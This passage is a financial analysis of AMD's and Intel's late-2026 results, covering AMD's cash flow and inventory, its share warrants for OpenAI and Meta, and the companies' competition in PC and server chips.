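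AMD's forecast does not show how much each of the two causes contributes, but later results may. Morgan Stanley expected accelerators to bring in 42% of AMD's revenue in 2027. With the margins assumed above, that mix would produce an overall margin of 54.6%, barely lower than in the fourth quarter. If the margin fell to 52%, rising component costs or price competition would be a more likely explanation than the shift toward accelerators. On 2027 revenue of $94 billion, each percentage point of lost margin would reduce AMD's pre-tax profit by about $940 million, or around 3% of the earnings Morgan Stanley expected.

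### Where the cash went

Dina (2026), in *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*, reported that free cash flow fell by almost two thirds from a year earlier, while Jadeja put the fall at 70.9%. Both described a fall to $554 million, so they must have used different year-earlier figures, roughly $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion. The higher figure probably includes cash from a server-manufacturing business that AMD was selling in September 2025, when it had $3.99 billion of assets held for sale on its balance sheet.

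The comparison is with the third quarter of 2025, an unusually good quarter in which AMD's free cash flow more than tripled to a record at the time. AMD (2026) reported another record in the first quarter of 2026, so the cash squeeze is only a few months old.

Jadeja also pointed out that Broadcom had generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in a quarter. AMD looks weak by comparison, but Broadcom is larger and also sells a lot of software, which requires no inventory of wafers or memory.

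Inventory caused most of the strain on AMD's cash. It rose 35% in three months to $11.46 billion. The increase of about $3 billion in parts, unfinished chips and finished products was more than five times AMD's free cash flow for the quarter, although AMD may not have paid for all of it yet.

Buying parts uses cash before it affects profit. Suppose AMD spends $50 in one quarter on parts for a product that it delivers in the next quarter for $100, and the customer pays in the quarter after that. AMD reports a $50 profit in the second quarter. Its cash falls by $50 in the first quarter, does not change in the second, and rises by $100 in the third. While sales are growing quickly, AMD is buying parts for a bigger batch than the one its customers are paying for.

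According to Jadeja, AMD's management gave much the same explanation, attributing the drop in cash flow to working capital, which includes inventory and unpaid customer bills, and to capital spending that secured production capacity. Jadeja accepted that the inventory was meant to supply data-center products in 2027. 东方财富网 expected working capital and capital spending to keep using cash, so free cash flow may stay low for some time even if AMD meets its forecasts.

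Unsold products would cause the same fall in cash. One way to tell the two causes apart is to compare inventory with the sales it is meant to supply.

| End of quarter | Inventory | As a share of that quarter's revenue | As a share of the next quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $7.31 billion | 79% | 71% |
| June 2026 | about $8.5 billion | 74% | 63% |
| September 2026 | $11.46 billion | 86% | 67% (forecast) |

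AMD's inventory in September 2026 was high relative to the revenue it had just reported. Relative to the $17 billion it expected in the next quarter, though, inventory was a little lower than a year earlier. This supports AMD's explanation, but only if the forecast is right. If fourth-quarter revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, AMD would have far too much inventory.

The type of inventory also matters, because a company preparing to make a new product accumulates mostly raw materials and unfinished goods, while a company that can't find buyers accumulates finished goods. AMD's quarterly filings report these three categories separately. PC chips are the most likely to go unsold, because PC sales slowed late in the quarter. Su said AMD was matching its PC chip shipments to what final buyers were purchasing, so that computer makers and shops would not build up inventory. This could leave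 AMD holding more chips itself.

In 2025 AMD recorded $440 million of inventory charges because US export restrictions kept it from selling its MI308 accelerator in China. Customers wanted the chips, so strong demand does not rule out a loss on inventory. State limits on data-center construction could similarly leave AMD with Helios parts that customers want but can't install. AMD would have a better chance of selling those parts later or to someone else than it had with the MI308, but accelerators lose value quickly, and AMD is already discussing the next generation, the MI500, with customers. The MI308 charges equal about 4% of AMD's current inventory, so a loss of that size would be manageable.

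One poor quarter does not show how much cash AMD normally produces. Jadeja calculated on 11 November that AMD traded at 119 times its free cash flow. At the share price Jadeja used, that implies free cash flow of about $6.7 billion over the past year, of which the third quarter provided only 8%. If every quarter were like the third, the multiple would be more than 360. AMD's cash flow should recover strongly during 2027 if customers are paying for the racks it has been preparing to build. If cash flow does not recover, AMD's explanation will be much less convincing.

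### What AMD promised OpenAI and Meta

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant in October 2025 and gave Meta a similar one in February 2026, as part of a five-year, $60 billion chip deal between AMD and Meta. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026), published on the Swedish business site Realtid, summarizes AMD's filings, which say each customer can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

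The customers earn the shares in stages, a process known as vesting. Each stage depends on how many AI chips the customer has bought and on AMD's share price. OpenAI's first stage comes with its first gigawatt of AMD systems. Meta's last stage requires an AMD share price of $600.

AMD's shares passed $600 before the report, prompting Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. The price by itself does not entitle Meta to those shares, because Meta must also buy the chips, and AMD had only just begun to deliver them.

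Reuters reported that Meta could buy as much as 10% of AMD. The 160 million shares promised to Meta equal 9.8% of the roughly 1.64 billion that already exist, but AMD would issue new shares for Meta, so Meta would own 8.9% of the larger total. If OpenAI also earned all of its shares, the two companies would together own just over 16% of AMD.

Estimates of what the shares are worth vary with AMD's share price. Colliander put the total at about $170 billion on 4 November, using a price of around $540. Three weeks later Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, valued each warrant at about $72.6 billion. Both calculations include shares that Meta could not earn at those prices, because the last stage of its warrant requires a share price of $600. At that price, all 320 million shares would be worth $192 billion.

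### How the warrants affect revenue and profit

Critics had complained about deals of this kind well before November. AMD then reported a charge of $1.097 billion, or 66 cents a share, for its own deals. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) noted that the charge came as AMD began to ship the accelerators covered by the deals. The charge was slightly larger than the 63-cent gap between AMD's official and adjusted earnings per share, so AMD's other adjustments must have increased official earnings a little overall.

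US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount. Suppose AMD promises a customer one million shares, worth $200 each at the time, if it buys $1 billion of chips. AMD would report revenue of $800 million, because the shares are in effect a $200 million price cut. If AMD's share price then rises to $500, the promised shares become worth another $300 million, but that increase does not reduce revenue. A company that has to revalue its warrants records the increase as a separate charge.

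AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so its $1.097 billion charge appears to come from an increase in their value. In the example, the customer ends up with shares worth half of what it paid for the chips, but revenue reflects a discount of only a fifth, and adjusted earnings exclude the rest of the shares' value.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the charge out. It depends mostly on AMD's share price, so including it would make profit look worse whenever investors became more optimistic about the company. The third quarter ended on 26 September, one day after AMD's shares reached a then-record $639. If the price is much lower at the end of December, the shares that AMD has already accounted for will be worth less, and part of the third-quarter charge could reverse without any change in AMD's business.

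Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, nevertheless expected the quarterly revaluations to grow. The charge so far is tiny compared with the value of all 320 million promised shares, which would have been about $204 billion at $639 a share. As customers take more deliveries and earn more shares, adjusted earnings will leave out more of the cost.

### How much the new shares could cost shareholders

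Ehsan (2026), in *AMD Just Doubled Its Own Long-Term Growth Target for 2027*, raised the problem of dilution: new shares divide the same profit among more shares, so earnings per share can grow more slowly than revenue. Hu said on the call that dilution begins only when customers have met the conditions for earning and using their warrants, and AMD expects to give more detail on the timing in 2027.

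AMD will also issue shares to buy World Labs, a startup that builds models of three-dimensional environments and is led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. AMD agreed in September to pay $8.2 billion, all in shares, and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. At the closing price on 3 November, that would take about 17 million shares.

The last column of the table shows how much yearly profit AMD would need from each deal to keep earnings per share at $18.77, Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027.

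| Deal | New shares | Compared with existing shares | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta warrant | up to 160 million | 9.8% | $3.0 billion |
| OpenAI warrant | up to 160 million | 9.8% | $3.0 billion |
| World Labs | about 17 million | 1.0% | $0.3 billion |

World Labs is a small part of the total, but it is unlikely to earn $300 million soon. AMD wants the company's researchers mainly for their knowledge of how AI models are developing, and Li is to become AMD's chief scientist. Paying in shares also meant that AMD did not need $8.2 billion in cash, nearly 15 times its free cash flow for the third quarter.

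The Meta deal could easily earn more than $3 billion a year. If it brings in $12 billion of annual revenue, the 50% margin assumed earlier would leave $6 billion of gross profit before deducting the warrant, or about $5 billion after tax. Shareholders would be better off by around $2 billion a year despite the dilution.

That calculation assumes Meta would have bought nothing without the warrant. If it would have bought half the chips anyway, the deal added only $2.5 billion of yearly profit, and shareholders lost out. On these assumptions, the deal pays off only if the warrant brought in at least three fifths of Meta's orders. The shares will still exist after the five years, so the deal will keep paying off only if Meta remains a good customer.

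Supporters of the deal can point out that Meta receives all of its shares only if AMD's shareholders do very well. AMD began 2026 at about $214 a share, so at $600 the existing shares would have gained roughly $630 billion. Few shareholders would regret giving Meta and OpenAI $192 billion of stock if the deals had caused most of that gain, but much of it could have come from server CPUs and wider enthusiasm for AI.

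### Whether the deals exaggerate demand

Colliander reported unnamed critics' broader complaint that AI companies have become one another's customers, suppliers and investors. AMD's warrants are part of a trend. The chip company Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

The worry is that money or shares a supplier gives its customers will come back to it as sales. A customer such as OpenAI could sell the AMD shares it earns and spend the proceeds on AMD chips. AMD would report the sales, investors might bid up its shares in response, and the rest of the warrant would become more valuable. AMD's shareholders would then be funding some of the demand that had raised the share price.

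If AMD's share price falls instead, the warrants are worth less and some stages move out of reach, giving customers less reason to buy from AMD. A fall in AI shares would probably make it harder for OpenAI to raise money elsewhere at the same time.

At $600 a share, the 160 million AMD shares promised to Meta would be worth $96 billion, more than the $60 billion it may spend on the chips. An order on those terms is weaker evidence of demand than one at full price. But Meta could not count on the shares reaching that value when it signed. At AMD's share price at the start of the year, they were worth about $34 billion, and the warrant was worth less than that because its last stage required the price to almost triple.

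AMD has also been investing cash in its customers. On 28 October, less than a week before its results, it agreed to invest $1 billion in a share sale by Meta, after Nvidia had put in $3 billion, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). This is almost twice AMD's third-quarter free cash flow, which will not reflect the investment because the measure deducts only spending on buildings and equipment. For Meta, $1 billion would cover about one month of purchases under its deal with AMD, so it can hardly be the reason Meta is buying.

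The same argument is more serious in Anthropic's case. Lilly (2026) reported in *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* that AMD agreed in July to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of systems and to invest up to $5 billion in the company. At roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, the systems would cost about $26 billion, so AMD could be providing almost a fifth of what Anthropic pays it. But AMD gets Anthropic shares in return, which it can now sell on the stock market, so the investment is a subsidy only if AMD paid too much for them.

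Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters after the report that the incentives had probably mattered for some of AMD's sales, but that there was also pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia. The structure of the warrants supports this view up to a point, because customers earn shares only by buying chips, not in advance. Meta also has a large advertising business and does not depend on AMD's shares to pay its bills.

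But if customers wanted an alternative to Nvidia anyway, as O'Donnell's defense suggests, AMD could have offered them fewer shares. It may still have been right to use shares to win its first large orders, since Meta and OpenAI gave other buyers a reason to trust its accelerators. AMD's later deal with Anthropic is slightly encouraging, because AMD agreed to buy shares in Anthropic instead of giving away its own.

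The warrants can't explain most of AMD's third-quarter revenue. They reward purchases of AI accelerators, which brought in less than server CPUs that quarter and made up under a third of AMD's total revenue. OpenAI and Meta bought only some of those accelerators. The criticism is stronger for the 2027 outlook, in which AMD expects accelerator sales to grow fastest and much of the supply to go to customers that hold its warrants or have received investments from it.

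## What the forecast was taken to say about Intel

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast was $1.5 billion higher than Intel's, and technology news sites reported that AMD was about to outsell Intel for the first time. It probably will, but only because of its AI accelerators, a product Intel sells very few of. Intel still seems to bring in more revenue than AMD from both PC chips and server CPUs. AMD's share of server shipments is growing and reached 35.5% in the third quarter. But Intel's weak forecast, which sent its shares down 29%, was due more to the PC slump and higher costs than to customers leaving for AMD.

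### Checking the "first time" claim

The claim first appeared in Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, which Dina credited a day later. AMD forecast revenue of $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion, and Intel forecast $15 billion to $16 billion. Even if AMD finished at the bottom of its range and Intel at the top, AMD would be $490 million ahead. Intel could stay ahead only if it did much better than it expects or AMD did much worse. Both companies' third quarters ended on 26 September, so the forecasts cover comparable periods.

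Past results support the word "first". Intel (2025) reported revenue of $13.7 billion for the third quarter of 2025, compared with AMD's $9.25 billion. In the fourth quarter, Intel again reported $13.7 billion, and AMD reported about $10.3 billion. For the first quarter of 2026, Intel forecast at least $11.7 billion, and AMD's revenue was $10.25 billion. In the second quarter, AMD's revenue reached $11.54 billion, while Intel's PC business alone brought in $8.88 billion. Intel would still have been ahead if its data-center business had brought in just $2.7 billion, and that business had brought in about $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

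The gap was wider in earlier years. AMD's quarterly revenue had never reached $9.25 billion before the third quarter of 2025, while Intel's has been above that in every quarter since the middle of 2009.

AMD will not outsell Intel in 2026. AMD's forecast implies revenue of about $52.2 billion for the year. Intel's third-quarter revenue and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast add up to $32 billion, so Intel would fall behind only if its first-half revenue were below $20.2 billion. The low end of Intel's first-quarter forecast and its second-quarter PC revenue already add up to $20.6 billion. AMD should outsell Intel in 2027 if its outlook is right. It expects at least $94 billion that year, while Intel would bring in $62 billion over four quarters at its forecast pace.

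These forecasts are for revenue, not the number of chips sold. Intel ships more than twice as many PC and server processors as AMD, but AMD also sells accelerators and complete racks, which cost far more than a PC processor.

### Intel's results and the fall in its shares

Intel reported on 29 October, five days before AMD. Its third-quarter revenue rose 21% to $16.51 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Data-center revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, Intel's fastest growth in that business in 15 years, while revenue from the group that sells PC chips fell 5% to $8.1 billion. Adjusted earnings more than doubled, from 23 to 52 cents a share. Net income under US accounting rules fell 18%, but the year-earlier figure was unusually high because items that Intel leaves out of adjusted earnings had added 67 cents a share.

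Investors sold Intel shares because of the company's forecast. Intel expected revenue to fall 6% from the third quarter at the midpoint of its range, and adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share, less than half what it had just reported. The shares fell 20% in extended trading, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026), and were down 28.58% by the close on 30 October. TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) noted that the quarter had gone well and that Intel had beaten analysts' earnings estimates.

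The 29% fall in Intel's share price is easier to explain by the change in earnings than by the 6% drop in revenue. Intel would earn $2.08 a share over a year at its third-quarter rate, but $1 at the rate it forecast for the fourth quarter. Investors who thought the lower rate might last had reason to value the company at much less.

Lower sales explain only part of that change. Intel's gross margin under US accounting rules was 43% in the third quarter, and it forecast 37.1% for the fourth. On those figures, its gross profit would fall by $1.35 billion and its revenue by $1 billion, so its production costs would rise by about $340 million. Chip factories cost nearly as much to run when they are partly idle, so Intel's costs might not fall with its sales. For them to rise, some other expense must be growing, such as materials, new production lines or write-downs of unsold chips. Competition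 from AMD would normally affect Intel's revenue rather than its costs.

### Weak PC sales, expensive memory and short supply

News reports agreed that the PC slump was a cause but differed on other causes. Wheatley (2026), in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*, blamed the PC market. Kitson (2026), in *Intel beats quarterly expectations, but shares plunge on gloomy outlook*, also cited operational obstacles in Intel's data-center division, and Quasim (2026), in *Intel shares plunge 23% after weak forecast*, also cited chip shortages and rising costs.

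Demand from AI data centers has driven up the price of memory and storage, which is partly why PC sales have slumped. The spending that raises AMD's accelerator sales therefore also reduces demand for PC chips from both AMD and Intel.

Research firms estimated that PC shipments had fallen by 21% to 22.4%, EconoTimes reported. PC processor shipments had fallen by only 6.5% year over year, according to Peddie (2026) in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*. The estimates may not cover exactly the same products, but a gap that wide suggests that chipmakers had been shipping more processors than PC makers were using. If so, PC makers have spare chips to use up, and their orders will fall further before they recover.

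Lilly (2026), in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, quoted an email from Dean McCarron, president of Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU sales. McCarron said Intel and AMD had both indicated that PC processors would decline by more than 20% in the fourth quarter. He also described "a rapid softening in PC demand late in the third quarter".

The same slump hurts Intel more than AMD because Intel depends more on PCs, which brought in 49% of its third-quarter revenue, compared with 22% of AMD's. A 20% fall in PC revenue would cost Intel about $1.6 billion, or 10% of its total revenue, and AMD about $600 million, or 4%. Intel's loss would be larger than the whole decline it forecast, so its other businesses would have to be growing.

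Intel's problem in servers is a shortage of supply. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said demand for CPUs remained strong and making more Xeon server processors was an immediate priority. Peddie also found that server demand exceeded supply. Intel makes many of its own chips, so it cannot simply order more from another manufacturer. Factory space freed by falling PC sales helps only if it can make the Xeon models customers want.

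### Where AMD's lead comes from

Neither company forecasts revenue by product, so comparing their product lines requires assumptions. The table below uses three assumptions: PC revenue falls by 20% at both companies, AMD's accelerator revenue is $6.5 billion, and gaming, embedded and other revenue stays at its third-quarter level. The rest of each company's forecast then has to come from server CPUs, though Intel's figure also includes its other data-center products.

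| Fourth quarter, estimated | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | $6.5 billion | very little | +$6.5 billion |
| Server CPUs | $6.2 billion | $7.9 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| PC chips | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | −$4.1 billion |
| Everything else | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $15.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

Without accelerators, AMD's revenue would be $10.5 billion, $5 billion less than Intel's. Server CPUs, where the two compete directly, reduce AMD's overall lead.

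This result does not depend much on the assumptions. AMD expected accelerators to bring in more than server CPUs, so its server CPU revenue can hardly exceed $6.4 billion, half of its data-center total. If Intel's PC revenue fell by only 10%, Intel would still need about $7.1 billion from data centers to reach its forecast. However, some of Intel's data-center revenue comes from products other than CPUs, so its lead over AMD in server CPUs is smaller than it appears in the table.

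AMD was $3.1 billion behind Intel in the third quarter, so the forecasts imply a swing of $4.6 billion in three months. If AMD's accelerators brought in about $3.5 billion in the third quarter, their growth accounts for $3 billion of the swing, or almost two thirds. Another $1 billion comes from the PC slump, which reduces Intel's revenue more than AMD's. AMD's faster growth in server CPUs accounts for only about $600 million.

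AMD seems further ahead in data centers as a whole. It earned $8.55 billion there in the third quarter, while Intel earned $7.3 billion, but that comparison includes the accelerators. AMD had already passed Intel on this measure a year earlier, when it earned about $4.3 billion and Intel earned about $4.1 billion.

AMD pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make its chips and has no counterpart to Intel's contract manufacturing business, Intel Foundry. The foundry reported revenue of $6.7 billion, up 58%, but most of that came from other parts of Intel. Data centers and PCs account for $15.4 billion of Intel's $16.51 billion in revenue, so outside foundry customers and Intel's other businesses combined brought in at most $1.1 billion. Adding the foundry's $6.7 billion to the comparison would count most of it twice.

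AMD's lead over Intel should be much larger in profit than in revenue. Intel has about 5.5 billion shares, judging by its third-quarter net income, so adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share would be roughly $1.4 billion. AMD's forecast implied an adjusted operating profit of about $5.6 billion. Even if tax took a quarter of that, AMD would earn three times as much as Intel on only 10% more revenue. Their third-quarter profits were much closer. AMD earned about $3.5 billion on an adjusted basis, compared with about $2.9 billion for Intel, but under US accounting rules Intel's profit of $3.32 billion was higher than AMD's $2.43 billion.

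### Market share in PCs and servers

Mercury Research publishes the most widely quoted estimates of how Intel and AMD divide the market for x86 processors, a family of chips that can all run the same software. The table shows AMD's share of units, and Intel has nearly all the rest. The server figure comes from Lilly, and the others come from Olšan's *Intel zastavil rozjezd AMD*, a Czech analysis of Mercury's data.

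| AMD's share of x86 units | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PCs | 33.6% | 35.0% | 29.9% |
| Notebooks | 21.9% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| All PCs | 25.4% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Servers | | | 35.5% |
| PCs and servers | 25.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% |

These figures showed Intel gaining overall share for the first time since the second quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. But the gain was small and came from a low base. Intel's share of PC and server processors had fallen below 70% in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since 1995, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, and it was still just under 70% in the third.

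(Some reports gave AMD 33.9% of the overall market instead of 30.1%. The higher figure includes embedded chips and the processors that AMD makes for Sony's and Microsoft's game consoles.)

All of Intel's gain came from desktops, where it took back five percentage points of share in one quarter. Olšan doubted that better Intel products were the main reason. AMD sells many of its desktop chips to people who build their own PCs, and component sales to them have in many cases halved since 2025. Intel is stronger with the large PC makers, whose sales have held up better. Peddie also found the self-build market weak, because gamers had bought early, in late 2025, to avoid the rise in memory prices. If this explanation is right, AMD lost share because people who build their own PCs bought less, and it may regain some when memory gets cheaper.

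Olšan also raised the possibility that PC makers would cut their orders from AMD much more than their orders from Intel, as they seem to have done when PC sales collapsed in 2022 and they had too much stock, perhaps because they did not want to upset their main supplier. If that happened again, AMD would lose more PC revenue in 2027 than the market's decline alone implies. One quarter of desktop figures is not enough to show whether this is happening, and AMD's notebook share, which would also be expected to fall, rose slightly.

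AMD is still gaining share in servers. Its share of units rose from 27.2% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33.2% a year later, according to HotHardware, and has since reached 35.5%. Peddie's estimate for the third quarter is slightly lower, at 34.1% of 8.13 million server CPUs.

AMD's share of server revenue is larger because its chips cost more. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 46.2% of revenue on 33.2% of units, as PC Gamer's *AMD now owns 38.1% of the overall x86 CPU market* reported from Mercury's data. The average AMD server chip therefore sold for about 73% more than the average Intel one:

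(46.2 ÷ 33.2) ÷ (53.8 ÷ 66.8) = 1.73

If the price difference had stayed the same, AMD's 35.5% share of units in the third quarter would have given it about 49% of revenue. The true figure was probably lower, because Intel's data-center revenue grew much faster than the number of chips it sold, which suggests that its average price was catching up. The estimates of accelerator revenue used above would put AMD at about 41%, though any other products included in Intel's total would make that figure too low. On either estimate, AMD is close enough that it could pass Intel in server CPU revenue during 2027, long before it sells as many chips.

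Mercury's market-share figures leave out processors based on Arm designs, which Lilly noted are spreading in markets that x86 chips have long dominated. So AMD can gain share from Intel in those figures while losing share of the wider server market.

### Whether AMD is taking Intel's customers

One interpretation of the two forecasts is that AMD is growing because Intel's customers are leaving. Another is that both companies face more server demand than they can meet, and that Intel's problems are in PCs and in its factories. The market-share figures partly support both interpretations.

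Server CPU shipments rose 20% in a year, according to Mercury figures reported by Tom's Hardware. AMD's share in the third quarter of 2025 was probably about 28%, since it was 27.2% early that year and 30% at the end. On that assumption, AMD sold roughly 50% more server chips than a year earlier and accounted for almost three quarters of the growth, while Intel sold 7% or 8% more.

That is an improvement for Intel. In the first quarter, according to Mercury, Intel's server shipments were roughly flat while AMD's rose strongly, so AMD took practically all of the growth.

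By a rough estimate, if Intel had kept 72% of server units, it would have sold about 12% more of them in the third quarter, worth up to $850 million. Its PC revenue is expected to fall by about twice that amount in a single quarter, while it lost the server share over a year. Intel also could not have made all of the extra server chips, because it was already short of supply.

The shortage makes the two interpretations hard to separate. A cloud company that can't get the Xeon processors it wants may buy EPYC instead, and the sale counts both as a customer AMD took and as a result of Intel's supply problem. Because both chips run the same software, some of these buyers could return once Intel can deliver. Others will have tested AMD's chips, found them satisfactory and kept buying them. AMD's higher average price suggests that many customers choose EPYC for what it can do, since buyers who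 only wanted a substitute would be less willing to pay more.

AMD did take PC customers from Intel over the year. Intel sold about 11% fewer PC processors than a year earlier and AMD sold about 8% more, in a market that shrank by 6.5%, based on Peddie's estimate of total shipments and Mercury's market shares. If Intel had kept its share, its shipments would have fallen by only 6.5%, so the loss of share accounts for around two fifths of its decline. All of that loss was in notebooks, as Intel's share of desktops rose. But Intel gained PC share between the second and third quarters, so competition from AMD does not explain why Intel's outlook worsened so suddenly in October.

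Share prices are weak evidence for the same view. Intel rose 2% on the evening of AMD's report, which suggests that investors did not think AMD was growing mainly at Intel's expense. Intel's bad news on 30 October had also hurt AMD's shares. *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported that AMD was down 10% and the PC maker Dell 13% before the market opened that day. Investors seem to have treated each company's results as information about markets the two companies share.

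However, the 2% gain in Intel's shares does not prove that Intel is keeping its customers. AMD's report showed strong server demand, which was good news for Intel, but it also showed that AMD was growing faster. At most, the gain shows that the good news mattered more to traders that evening, and Intel's shares may have been recovering anyway.

### The case for Intel's recovery

The argument for a recovery rests on servers. Intel's data-center revenue grew by 59% in the second quarter and 78% in the third, and over the year it rose by about $3.2 billion, or $800 million a quarter on average. Two more quarters at that pace would make up for a 20% fall in PC revenue. Martin had already seen signs of a comeback in August, when Intel pointed to a growing number of long-term supply agreements. An executive at an American company that builds systems with AMD and Intel chips had also noticed that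 Intel's sales staff were paying the company more attention.

Intel sold perhaps 8% more server CPUs than a year earlier, so most of the 78% growth must have come from higher prices, more expensive models and other data-center products. That is good for profits while chips are scarce. But if both companies increase supply in 2027, customers will have more choice, and Intel could sell more processors without earning much more from them.

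On 18 November, Intel (2026) also announced that it would work with Microsoft on the infrastructure of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, using Xeon processors and Intel's advanced packaging. The packaging could be important because a shortage of it limits how many AI accelerators other companies can make. Intel could therefore earn money from the AI boom without designing a successful accelerator of its own. For now, outside customers bring in so little revenue that the foundry's 58% growth mostly reflects how many chips Intel makes for itself.

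The PC business will probably get worse first. Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, expected the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027, and Peddie also expected difficult conditions until then. Intel's server growth would have to offset falling PC sales for three quarters or more, while AMD sells a new generation of server chips and expects its server CPU revenue to double.

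Intel's margin is a harder problem than AMD's success with EPYC. Intel can still sell every Xeon it makes, at least while the shortage lasts, but higher sales will not help shareholders much if costs rise as fast. For the fourth quarter, Intel expected to keep about 37 cents of each dollar of revenue after product costs, less than in the third quarter of 2025 or 2026. Rising server sales and a rising margin had both supported the idea of a turnaround before October, but after that forecast investors had evidence only of rising sales.
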